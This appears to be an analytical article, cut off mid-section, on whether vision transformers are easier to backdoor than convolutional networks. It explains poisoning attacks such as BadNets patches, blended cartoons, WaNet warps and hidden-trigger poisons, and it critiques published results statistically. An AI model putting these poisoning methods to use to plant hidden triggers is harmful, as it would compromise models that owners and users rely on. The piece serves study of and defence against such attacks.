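# Are vision transformers easier to backdoor than convolutional networks? What the measurements show

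## Backdoors, the two architectures and how susceptibility is measured

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker trains the network to link a secret pattern, called the trigger, with a class the attacker chooses. The finished network classifies ordinary photographs about as accurately as a clean one, so its owner has little reason to distrust it, but it outputs the chosen class whenever the trigger appears in an image. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means adding some altered images to the training data and doesn't require access to the network itself. The altered images can go unnoticed because people gather large training sets from the web and nobody looks at every image.

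Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image. They have led image recognition since their success in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Vision transformers (ViTs), introduced in 2020, cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Several research groups have since measured whether one architecture is easier to backdoor than the other, and their results conflict. Their experiments also differ in the trigger, the number of altered images and the share of the network that the victim retrains.

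### Planting a backdoor

In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) backdoored a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained only on clean data. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer who checked only the average would have accepted the network. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network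 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In that scenario the attacker runs the whole training process for a customer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, who has no knowledge of the network or access to the training data and can only add a few images. About 50 poisoned faces in a training set of some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90% on a face-recognition system.

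### Families of trigger

A patch trigger is a small picture that the attacker pastes in one place, like the yellow square. Write x for the original image, t for an image that holds the trigger, and m for a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. Pixel by pixel, the altered image is

x' = (1 - m)x + m t

so the trigger replaces the original completely inside the mask and changes nothing outside it.

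A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon, or a field of random noise, into every pixel:

x' = (1 - alpha)x + alpha t

With alpha at 0.02, a pixel of brightness 100 (out of 255) under a trigger pixel of 250 becomes 103, which no one will notice. With alpha at 0.2, it becomes 130. Chen and colleagues recommended a small alpha for the training images, which a person might inspect, and a larger one for the attack itself, because their success rate rose with alpha. *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did the same, using 0.02 or 0.04 in training and 0.2 in testing. A blended attack therefore has two strengths, and its success rate means little without both. Pasting and full-image blending are special cases of one formula, given in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which mixes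 the trigger in at strength alpha inside a mask. Setting alpha to 1 gives pasting, and a mask that covers the whole image gives full-image blending.

Warping adds no foreign content to an image. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) lay a coarse grid of control points over the image (4 by 4 in their experiments), give each point a small random shift, interpolate the shifts into a smooth field over all pixels and clip the field at the border. Each pixel of the altered image then takes its colour from a slightly displaced spot in the original. In their inspection test, people mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, against 8.7% of patched and 1.4% of blended images. Networks trained on only clean and warped images learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so Nguyen and Tran added a third kind of training image, with a randomly disturbed warp and the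 correct label. A study that adds only warped images with the target label to the training set is therefore running a different attack, even if it calls the attack WaNet.

The last family of attacks gives every image its own trigger. In one attack described in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), the attacker trains a generator that computes a separate invisible pattern for each picture, and the network learns to react to all of them. Papers don't always put the same attack in the same family. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes WaNet as sample-specific, presumably because its one fixed warp changes different pixels in different pictures. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) calls it "blending-based". So if two studies disagree on whether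 transformers resist blended triggers, one may have tested a faint cartoon and the other a warp.

### Labels and source classes

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and gives them the target's label, so a stop sign might be labeled as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned image has the label a person would give it. The simplest version adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. It tends to be weaker than dirty-label poisoning because the network can classify these images from their ordinary content, so training puts less pressure on it to learn the trigger.

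Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, found a way around that weakness which also keeps the trigger out of the training data. They start with a picture of the target class and one of a source class, the class they want the network to misread, and paste the trigger on the source picture. Then they adjust the target picture to bring its internal features in the network close to those of the triggered source picture. They do this by minimising ||f(z) - f(s')||², where z is the adjusted picture, s' the triggered source picture and f the map from a picture to its features. Every pixel of z stays within 16 brightness levels of the original, so a person still sees the target class and the label is right. When the victim trains a new final layer on such images, the boundary between the classes moves, and triggered source pictures end up on the wrong side of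 it. A trigger of 30 by 30 pixels, under 2% of the image, could cut accuracy on unseen pictures from 98% to 40%.

Because f belongs to a particular network, the poisons are fitted to that network, and a comparison between architectures has to state which network's features were used to craft them. The method also relies on fixed features, so if the victim trains every weight, the features change and may no longer match. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), an attack designed for this harder case, the attacker periodically retrains a stand-in network while crafting the poisons.

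Attacks also differ in which images they are meant to misdirect. In an all-to-one attack, the model classifies triggered images from any class as a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, it classifies triggered images from class i as class i + 1. A source-specific attack has one source class and one target class, such as stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs. Yuan and colleagues poisoned images from every class except the target. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, used one source class and one target class at a time and averaged over ten pairs. For each pair, their success rate doesn't measure the trigger's effect on images from the other 998 classes.

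### How each architecture takes in a picture

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels. The layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a yellow corner responds to it anywhere in the image. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so only outputs in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image.

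A vision transformer starts by cutting. In the original design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), a picture of H by W pixels yields HW/P² square patches of side P. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector, or token, adds information about its position and puts one extra token in front, the class token, whose final state supplies the classification. In a self-attention layer every token produces a query, a key and a value, each by way of a learned matrix. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, scales the scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1:

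Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The token's new content is the sum of all values with those weights. Distance in the picture places no limit on this exchange, so the view is global after the first such layer. Some preference for neighbouring pixels survives even so, because they share a token from the start, a point from *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024).

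A white square of 16 by 16 pixels pasted in the top left corner of the image fills exactly one of the 196 tokens. If training raises the attention weight of that token, the class token can take information directly from the trigger, and the rest of the image has little influence. If the square is shifted 8 pixels to the right and 8 down, it covers a quarter of each of four tokens, mixed with ordinary content. Yuan and colleagues tested both placements for this reason. A CNN has no grid of tokens. Its filters detect the edges and corners of the square, and later layers combine them.

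A faint cartoon blended over the whole picture at alpha = 0.02 changes no pixel by more than about 5 levels of 255, so no single token stands out. Each token also holds a different part of the cartoon. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model must therefore find different features in different patches to recognise the trigger. A CNN can sum many weak filter responses over the image, which might suit a faint pattern better, but a transformer can also combine evidence from 196 tokens. Neither design settles which network is easier to backdoor with such a trigger. The architectures give a reason to expect a difference, and perhaps a guess at its direction for pasted squares, but its size has to be measured by experiment.

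### What the studies count

The poison rate is the number of altered images divided by the number of training images. Rates can be hard to compare across papers because some attackers replace clean images with altered ones and others add altered copies. In a set of 50,000, 5,000 poisons "at 10%" make up 10% of the final set in the first case and 9.1% in the second. The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. Subramanya and colleagues used 600 poisons, which they give as 0.05% of ImageNet. But all 600 carry the label of a single class, which has about 1,200 clean images, so roughly a third of the images with that label are poisons. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, which is 200 times the 0.05% rate.

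The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. It depends on which images are counted. On a dataset of ten equal classes, a clean network has an ASR of about 10% if the test set includes the target class, because those images already belong to it. Without them, a clean network scores close to zero, and Yuan and colleagues report 0.01% to 0.02% for theirs on ImageNet. Some testers also require a minimum confidence; Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if its probability was above 0.85.

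Clean accuracy is accuracy on untouched test images. For a backdoored network, the same measure is called "poisoned-model accuracy" or, in some papers, "backdoor accuracy", although it doesn't involve triggered images. The useful figure is the gap between this accuracy and that of an identical network trained without poisoned data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a typical case, in which the backdoored network reached 97.72% and the clean one 97.97%, with a poison rate of 1.4% and an ASR of 99.2%.

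### Which weights the poison can reach

Training from scratch starts from random weights, and the poisoned images can shape all of them. Few people train a large network that way for a small task. Most people download one that someone else pretrained on a big dataset and adapt it, commonly in one of two ways.

With a frozen backbone, the pretrained weights stay fixed and the victim trains only a new final linear layer. Chen and colleagues did this with one of their two face-recognition networks and trained the other from scratch. Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbone in their comparison of architectures. Poisoned examples cannot change the features a frozen backbone extracts, so the new layer can only learn to connect the target class to whatever trace of the trigger those features already contain. A difference in ASR between two frozen networks therefore comes from their pretrained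 features, which depend on the pretraining images and recipe as well as on the architecture.

In full fine-tuning, the victim continues training all the weights on the new dataset, usually in small steps. The network can learn to detect the trigger if it can't already, and how well it does so depends on the length of training and the size of the steps. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, on small datasets. Yuan and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for one more pass over a poisoned version of the same dataset, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

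All three comparisons start with clean pretraining and add the poison at the later stage. Poisoned pretraining followed by clean training is a separate threat. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs, it was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

### Success rates near 100%

Strong attacks bring every network's ASR close to 100%. With the warping trigger, Doan and colleagues measured ASRs between 98.27% and 99.99% on five networks and three datasets. Because an ASR cannot exceed 100%, a real difference in susceptibility may appear as a gap of only a point or so, which is called the ceiling effect. Some gaps of that size may also be negligible.

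Two other ways of writing the same number help. The failure rate is 1 - ASR, the share of triggered images on which the attack does not work. The log-odds are ln(ASR / (1 - ASR)), which run from minus to plus infinity and so have no ceiling. Four invented success rates:

| ASR | Failure rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 83.4% | 16.6% | 1.61 |
| 99.0% | 1.0% | 4.60 |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 6.21 |

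If network A has an ASR of 99.0% and network B 99.8%, they differ by only 0.8 points, but the attack fails five times as often on A. In log-odds the gap is 1.6, as large as the gap between 50.0% and 83.4%. Equal gaps in log-odds do not necessarily mean the same thing, and log-odds are undefined at exactly 100%, but they show why a difference should not be dismissed only because it is near the top of the scale. It is better to weaken the attack, with fewer poisoned training samples or a fainter trigger, until the networks' ASRs spread out.

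Converting ASR to log-odds magnifies the noise as well as the gap. If the true success rate is p and the tester uses n independent images, the standard error of the measured ASR is √(p(1 - p)/n). CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, of which 9,000 lie outside the target class. On those 9,000, A's failure rate means 90 failures and B's means 18. The standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.05 points, much smaller than the 0.8-point gap. With 500 test images, the same rates mean 5 failures and 1 failure, a difference that a few unusual images could produce. The gap in log-odds is still 1.6, but its standard error rises from about 0.26 to 1.1.

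Small test sets make ASR estimates imprecise for source-specific attacks. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and Subramanya and colleagues count only images of the source class. At an ASR of 60%, the standard error for one pair of classes is about 7 points. With ten pairs, or 500 images, it falls to about 2.2 points, and to about 3.1 for a difference between two networks, if the images behave independently. They probably do not, since some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the real uncertainty is larger. These figures also leave out chance in training. A second run with a different random draw of poisoned images can give a different ASR on the same test set, and only repeated runs can measure that variation.

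### What "susceptible" can mean

The studies all examine whether a vision transformer is easier to backdoor than a convolutional network under the same attack. Doan and colleagues conclude that transformers are "at least as vulnerable" as CNNs, and Subramanya and colleagues rank the standard ViT as the least robust of the architectures they compared. Yuan and colleagues reach opposite answers for pasted-square and blended-image triggers.

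"More susceptible" can mean three things. The first is a higher ASR with the same trigger, poison rate and training. Most comparisons report this, but it is the measure most easily distorted when ASRs approach 100%. The second is needing fewer poisoned images to reach a given ASR, say 90%. Measuring this takes runs at several poison rates, and it matters more to an attacker who can plant 50 images but not 5,000. These two measures can disagree because the curves of ASR against poison rate can cross, so one network may have the higher ASR at a poison rate of 10% but the lower one at 0.1%. The third is losing less clean accuracy to the backdoor, which gives the owner less reason to suspect it. Of two networks with an ASR of 99%, one that loses 0.2 points of accuracy on ordinary images is more susceptible in this sense than one that loses 5.

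## Poisoning a linear classifier on frozen ImageNet features

Subramanya and colleagues attacked seven pretrained ImageNet networks and concluded that the standard ViT is the least robust and a network called ResMLP the most robust. The networks differ in how much attention they use. VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are ordinary CNNs without attention. ViT-Base is the standard transformer, and CaiT is a transformer with extra attention layers at the end for the class token. PatchConv is a convolutional network that ends in an attention block instead of the averaging step most CNNs use. ResMLP splits the image into patches as a transformer does, but mixes them with learned weights that are the same for every image.

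### The attack

Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbones and trained the final linear layer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes plus the 600 poisoned images, for 10 epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of 0.001. They used the same ten random class pairs as Saha and colleagues, such as lighter and bee, or hotdog and toyshop.

They ran BadNets and WaNet, whose poisons are altered source pictures with the target's label, and the clean-label hidden-trigger attack.

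The poison rate of 0.05% makes the attack look much lighter than it is, because 600 poisons added to a class with the usual 1,300 clean images make up 31.6% of that class (600/1,900). Saha and colleagues added 100 poisons to 800 clean target images and called this 12.5%, dividing by the clean images only. The same calculation here gives 46%. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.05% would mean 25 poisons in a class of 5,000, or 0.5%. The same poison rate can therefore describe attacks whose shares of the target class differ about sixtyfold.

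A high stated poison rate doesn't guarantee success either. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defence paper that follows Subramanya and colleagues in attacking transformers, applied BadNets to three sizes of ViT. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack failed on the tiny and small versions, so the experiments needed a rate of 10% to implant a backdoor on which to test the defence.

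### The results

Clean accuracy and attack success rates from Subramanya and colleagues, in percent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.58 | 63.00 | 55.00 | 12.80 | 43.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.73 | 56.20 | 41.80 | 26.00 | 41.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.88 | 52.40 | 34.80 | 32.22 | 39.80 |
| ViT-Base | 79.05 | 69.60 | 61.40 | 41.80 | 57.60 |
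| CaiT | 82.31 | 68.67 | 81.60 | 29.30 | 59.85 |
| PatchConv | 82.13 | 46.20 | 38.40 | 35.40 | 40.00 |
| ResMLP | 74.78 | 27.00 | 23.20 | 27.80 | 26.00 |

With these networks and weights, ViT-Base has a higher ASR than each of the three CNNs under all three attacks. This supports part of the claim that vision transformers are easier to backdoor.

ViT-Base and CaiT seem to share last place for robustness. The paper's abstract ranks ViT last, but its text calls CaiT "slightly less robust". CaiT's average is 2.25 points worse than ViT-Base's, and under the hidden-trigger attack it is 20 points worse. The order of the averages depends on the mix of attacks, since two of the three use a pasted patch. If the two patch attacks together count as much as the warping attack, the order reverses, with ViT-Base at 53.7% and CaiT at 52.2%. CaiT ranks low because of the patch attacks, while ViT-Base's weakness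 is spread more evenly across the attacks.

The results also don't track the amount of attention in a network. Under WaNet, CaiT's ASR is slightly below ResNet-50's. PatchConv uses attention and has the same average as the CNNs, so adding one attention block on top of a convolutional network may change little. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. CaiT and PatchConv both reach about 82%, yet the hidden-trigger attack works more than twice as often on CaiT.

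ResMLP has by far the lowest ASR under both patch attacks, but under WaNet its ASR of 27.80% is only the third lowest, after VGG16 (12.80%) and ResNet-18. VGG16 is the easiest of the CNNs to backdoor with a patch but the hardest of all seven networks to backdoor with WaNet's warp, so even among CNNs the order of robustness depends on the attack.

Subramanya and colleagues also ran a blended attack with a Hello Kitty picture on five class pairs, but didn't state the mixing strength. The ASR was 86.0% on ViT-Base and 62.0% on ResMLP. A BadNets attack with five source classes and one target gave 59.04% on ViT-Base and 21.44% on ResMLP. Both results agree with the main table, but neither experiment included a CNN, so they can't show whether transformers are easier than CNNs to backdoor with a blended trigger.

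### Sampling error

The paper gives no error bars for the main table, where each cell should be based on only 500 triggered images. At that sample size, ViT-Base's 69.60% under BadNets is 348 images and VGG16's 63.00% is 315. If the images were independent, the standard error of the 6.6-point gap would be about 3.0 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 1 to 12 points. Under that assumption, the gap probably isn't zero, but its size is very uncertain.

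The images are not independent, though, and the supplement shows how much the class pairs differ. It breaks the hidden-trigger results down by pair for four networks:

| Network | Lowest pair | Highest pair | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 32% | 84% | 61.4% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 22% | 62% | 41.8% | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 60% | 34.8% | 17.3 |
| PatchConv | 6% | 80% | 38.4% | 22.8 |

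Subramanya and colleagues say they expected this spread. All four networks were tested on the same pairs, so their results can be compared pair by pair. ViT-Base has a higher ASR than ResNet-50 on nine pairs and ties on the tenth, hotdog to toyshop, where both reach 60%. The mean difference is 26.6 points, with a standard error of 5.9. ViT-Base also has a higher ASR than ResNet-18 on eight of the ten pairs, with a mean difference of 19.6 points. These differences are real, at least for these weights.

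The 6.6-point BadNets gap between ViT-Base and VGG16 is less certain. The supplement has no per-pair results for BadNets or for VGG16, so the differences for each pair of classes can't be calculated. In the two hidden-trigger comparisons, those differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If they vary as much here, the standard error over ten pairs is about 6 points, almost as large as the gap itself. Another ten pairs might well show no gap between VGG16 and ViT-Base.

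PatchConv's average hidden-trigger ASR is close to ResNet-50's, but its ASR is higher on five pairs and lower on five, ranging from 52 points above ResNet-50's to 42 below. The similar averages are therefore a poor guide to how the two networks would compare on any given pair.

Three cells in the main table, 68.67, 32.22 and 29.30, can't be averages over 500 trials, because an average over ten pairs of 50 images has to be a multiple of 0.2. Most likely, one pair is missing from each. With 50 images per pair and at most ten pairs, 32.22 is possible only with nine pairs (145 of 450 images). Nine pairs would also give 68.67 (309 of 450), and 29.30 if 29.33 (132 of 450) was rounded to one decimal. These cells affect the ranking because they are CaiT's results under BadNets and WaNet and ResNet-50's under WaNet. If the missing pair was an easy or a hard one, the cell could be off by a few points,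 which is more than the 0.93 points between ViT-Base and CaiT under BadNets or the 2.92 between ResNet-50 and CaiT under WaNet.

### What a frozen backbone can measure

With all the other weights fixed, the experiment reduces to a small piece of algebra. Let f(x) be the features that the frozen network computes for picture x. The final layer gives class k the score

w_k · f(x) + b_k

and training can change only the weights w_k and the offsets b_k. Let v be the shift that the trigger causes in the features, so that a triggered picture has features f(x) + v. In practice v varies from picture to picture, but a constant shift is enough to show the mechanism.

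Take a picture of source class s that the clean layer classifies correctly, and call m its margin, the amount by which the score of s exceeds the score of target class t. The trigger adds (w_t - w_s) · v to the target's score relative to the source's. For the attack to work on this picture, it needs

(w_t - w_s) · v > m

and the target must also beat the other 998 classes. If v is zero, no choice of weights can satisfy this, because the layer receives the same input with and without the trigger. The poisons can't make v any larger either, because the backbone is frozen.

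A BadNets poison has the label t and enters the layer as f(s) + v, where f(s) is the features of a source picture and v is the change the trigger makes to them. If the layer is still confident that the picture belongs to the source class, a gradient step with learning rate η adds about η(f(s) + v) to the target class weights w_t and subtracts the same amount from the source class weights w_s, so w_t - w_s grows by about 2η(f(s) + v). Training on clean source pictures soon counteracts the growth along f(s), because the layer has begun to misclassify them. It hardly counteracts the growth along v, because clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so that part accumulates from one poison to the next.

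The accumulated part raises the target's relative score on triggered pictures by about 2η|v|² per step, so the increase is proportional to the square of the shift. Suppose two networks have the same margin of 6, and the trigger shifts the features by 3 in network A and by 1 in network B. A needs a weight of 2 along the direction of v, and each step adds 6η. B needs a weight of 6, and each step adds 2η. B therefore needs nine times as many steps, and its backdoor may still be incomplete after ten epochs.

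A frozen-backbone ASR therefore depends on the size of v compared with the margins, on how consistent v is across images, and on whether the classifier already uses the same direction to recognize clean classes, in which case the clean images do counteract the poisoning. Pretraining determines all of these. Feature scale also matters. If one network's features are ten times larger than another's, its final layer learns much faster at the same learning rate, so the same settings train the two layers by different amounts.

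The algebra also applies to the hidden-trigger attack, whose poisons have the label t and features close to f(s) + v. At the final layer, a perfect one is identical to a BadNets poison, and an imperfect one should be weaker. The hidden-trigger ASR is 4 to 18 points lower than the BadNets ASR on six of the seven networks. On CaiT it is 13 points higher, and the paper doesn't explain why. The optimisation may push CaiT's features further than a pasted patch does, or the two results may come from different versions of CaiT. The paper also doesn't specify whether each network got poisons fitted to its own features. If one network's poisons were used for all, this column partly measures how well they transfer.

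Subramanya and colleagues tested the idea of a readable shift by pasting a patch on a random half of ImageNet's images and training a linear classifier to tell from the frozen features which images had one. ViT had the highest accuracy on this task and also a high ASR, as the algebra predicts. However, the paper's text gives ResMLP the lowest accuracy and VGG16 a relatively high one, while the caption of the same figure gives VGG16 the lowest. One of them must be wrong, and they support opposite conclusions. If VGG16's features barely reflect the patch, its 63% under BadNets is hard to explain. The paper calls the experiment inconclusive, and a patch could be easy to detect and still shift the features too little to overcome the margins.

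WaNet provides a better check, because a slight warp should produce a small v. If v is small, f(s) + v is almost the same as f(s), and the poisons are effectively ordinary source pictures with the wrong label. The final layer can then learn the backdoor only by misclassifying some clean source pictures as well. This seems to have happened with ViT-Base, which classified 77.4% of clean source pictures correctly after the hidden-trigger attack but only 63.2% after the WaNet attack. The study's poisoned-model accuracy is meant to detect such damage but would hardly show it, because a 14-point loss in one class out of a thousand lowers overall accuracy by only 0.014 points.

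WaNet's success rates of 13% to 42% are also far below the 98% or more that Doan and colleagues measured with a warping trigger after training all the weights. The datasets and poison rates differ too, so the gap can't be attributed to freezing alone, but it is in the expected direction.

In the supplement, Subramanya and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on data with BadNets poisons, for 50 epochs and five class pairs. The ASR was 98.4% on ViT-Small and 89.2% on ResMLP, against 69.0% and 27.0% with frozen backbones. ResMLP's resistance therefore comes mostly from its frozen features, and it nearly disappears when the poison can affect every weight. Subramanya and colleagues say that the gap between the two networks shrinks, and it does fall from 42 to 9 percentage points. In log-odds, however, the gap is 1.8 with frozen backbones and 2.0 from scratch, where the attack fails on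 ResMLP almost seven times as often as on ViT-Small. The apparent shrinkage is a ceiling effect, since the ASR cannot exceed 100%. Unfortunately, the experiment included no CNN, so it cannot separate the effect of a CNN's architecture from that of its pretrained weights.

### Which weights, and what changed between versions

Because pretraining fixes v, the result depends on the choice of pretrained weights. The paper names the variants of two networks, CaiT S-24 and PatchConv B-60, but neither it nor its supplement identifies the weights or the data used to train them. It acknowledges that pretraining may have used different training and augmentation strategies for each architecture. It argues that comparing only the transformers is cleaner because they share a training framework. That would help in comparing CaiT with ResMLP, for example, but not ViT with the CNNs.

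The accuracies suggest that some rows of the table combine results from different sets of weights. ResMLP's accuracy is 74.78% without poison and 77.81% after the WaNet attack, and ViT-Base's goes from 79.05% to 80.78%. Six hundred mislabelled images can't plausibly improve a network by 3 points, and sampling noise is an unlikely explanation because the standard error on 50,000 validation images is only about 0.2 points. In the blended experiment the two networks reach 77.98% and 80.87%, almost the same as under WaNet. The WaNet and blended runs appear to have used different weights or image preprocessing from the BadNets and hidden-trigger runs. If so, the average ASRs for ResMLP and ViT-Base each combine results from two different networks.

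*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, claimed to be the first to show that vision transformers can be backdoored. It didn't rank the architectures. It tested the hidden-trigger attack on six networks, not including ResMLP, and BadNets only on ViT-Base, and had no WaNet results. It reported that the triggers had an ASR of 0% on clean networks, so the success rates are all due to the poison. Much of the paper was about a defence that blocks out the region a heat map highlights, which worked for transformers but not for CNNs.

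The ranking first appeared in the next version, *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2023), whose abstract ranks ResMLP first and ViT last for robustness. The published 2024 paper keeps that conclusion under a new title. It also reports that replacing the self-attention in a ViT-Small with ResMLP's layers lowers the ASR.

The hidden-trigger results for VGG16, the two ResNets, ViT-Base and PatchConv are the same in the 2022 preprint and the 2024 paper, but CaiT's changed. Its clean accuracy fell from 85.30% to 82.31% and its ASR from 83.9% to 81.60%, yet its figures after the defence (74.2% accuracy and 31.00% ASR) are identical in both versions. The 3-point drop in clean accuracy suggests that part of the row comes from a different CaiT or a different way of running it. Even in 2022, CaiT's ASR was over 20 points higher than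 ViT-Base's, so the data already contradicted the later ranking.

PatchConv has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Its clean accuracy is 80.00% in the preprint and in the defence experiment of the 2024 paper, but 82.13% in the main comparison. The hidden-trigger attack seems to lower PatchConv's accuracy by 1.87 points from the 82.13% baseline, the largest loss in the table, but there is no loss if the baseline is 80.00%. In every other case, the attacks lower overall accuracy by less than one point, so the architectures can't be told apart on this measure.

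## One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet: patch and blended triggers

In the frozen-backbone experiments, poisoned data could change only the final layer. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned every weight, but for only one epoch. They started from the official pretrained weights of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer designed to train well on ImageNet without a larger dataset. DeiT-T is the tiny version, and DeiT-S is the small one, about the size of ResNet-50. They fine-tuned each network on ImageNet at a learning rate of 0.00001, with 10% of the pictures carrying a trigger and the label "bullfrog". That makes about 128,000 poisoned pictures and 1,300 genuine bullfrogs, so 99% of the pictures with that label were poisoned.

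One trigger was a white square with its upper left corner at pixel (0,0) or (8,8). The other was a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. The ASRs, in percent, from Yuan and colleagues:

| Network | 16 px at (0,0) | 24 px at (0,0) | 32 px at (0,0) | 16 px at (8,8) | Blend, alpha 0.02 | Blend, alpha 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.53 | 92.74 | 93.53 | 92.43 | 94.83 | 99.22 |
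| ResNet-50 | 94.08 | 95.53 | 95.70 | 94.58 | 94.73 | 99.89 |
| DeiT-T | 96.29 | 97.10 | 97.52 | 91.07 | 21.21 | 91.48 |
| DeiT-S | 96.30 | 96.64 | 98.75 | 94.04 | 21.64 | 94.81 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable to patches and more robust to blends than convolutional networks. With a square patch at (0,0), both DeiTs have a higher ASR than both ResNets at every patch size. With the blended trigger, both ResNets have a higher ASR than both DeiTs at both blend strengths, and at alpha 0.02 the attack mostly fails on the DeiTs.

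ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-S on the faint blend (73 points, or 4.2 in log-odds) is much larger than DeiT-S's lead on the 16-pixel square (2.2 points, or 0.5 in log-odds). For the three squares at (0,0), DeiT's lead within each size-matched pair (DeiT-S with ResNet-50, DeiT-T with ResNet-18) is between 0.3 and 1.3 in log-odds.

Sampling error can't explain even the small gaps. If the tests used all 49,950 ImageNet validation images outside the target class, the standard error of the 2.2-point difference is about 0.14 points. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because the paper gives one figure per setting and no error bars. ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images was 72.90% after training with the 24-pixel square and 75.19% with the 32-pixel one, and there is no obvious reason the size of the square would cause that difference. If two similar runs can differ by 2 points in accuracy,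 a 2-point gap in ASR is weak evidence about architecture. The DeiTs lead in all three aligned settings, but those runs start from the same weights and use nearly the same trigger, so they aren't independent confirmations.

### How faint was the blend?

The alphas in the table are those of the training pictures. The attack itself used an alpha of 0.2, which can change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels. ResNet-50's ASR of 94.73% therefore measures how a network trained on a barely visible cartoon responds to one ten times stronger. Yuan and colleagues report no ASR at the training strength, so this figure doesn't show how the network would respond to the trigger it trained on.

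The cartoon was ten times stronger at test time than in training, which should help the attacker a good deal, yet the attack succeeded on only 21% of test images for the DeiTs. They had learned only a weak response to the trigger from 128,000 training images with a faint cartoon.

Doubling alpha to 0.04 seems to close the gap, from 73 points to 5 for DeiT-S and ResNet-50. In log-odds it hardly closes at all:

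| Network | Alpha 0.02 | Alpha 0.04 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.89 | 6.81 | 3.92 |
| DeiT-S | -1.29 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.91 | 4.85 | 1.94 |
| DeiT-T | -1.31 | 2.37 | 3.69 |

The gap stays nearly constant only for the larger pair, where it goes from 4.2 to 3.9. At alpha 0.04, the attack fails on 5.19% of pictures with DeiT-S, 47 times the 0.11% with ResNet-50. For the smaller pair, the gap falls from 4.2 to 2.5, so DeiT-T partly caught up with ResNet-18.

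DeiT-S reaches 94.81% at alpha 0.04, almost exactly what ResNet-50 reaches at 0.02 (94.73%). For this pair, the transformer needs a cartoon about twice as strong in the training data to end up with an equally effective backdoor. The difference in susceptibility is real but much less dramatic than 21% against 95%, and an attacker could make up for it by choosing a higher alpha that is still hard to see.

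*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) offers a possible cause. It tested adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to fool a clean network, and found that ViTs respond less than CNNs to high-frequency patterns, meaning detail that varies from pixel to pixel. If the DeiTs rely less on such detail, they might pick up less of a faint overlay. But the study did not test backdoors, and the explanation only partly fits a Hello Kitty cartoon, which has broad flat areas as well as sharp outlines. A trigger made of smooth colour gradients would test the explanation. If it is right, the DeiTs should learn that trigger about as easily as the ResNets do.

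### Moving the square off the token grid

The 16-pixel square fills one DeiT token at (0,0) and covers parts of four at (8,8). In each run the square is in the same place for training and testing, so the comparison measures how well the network learns each trigger.

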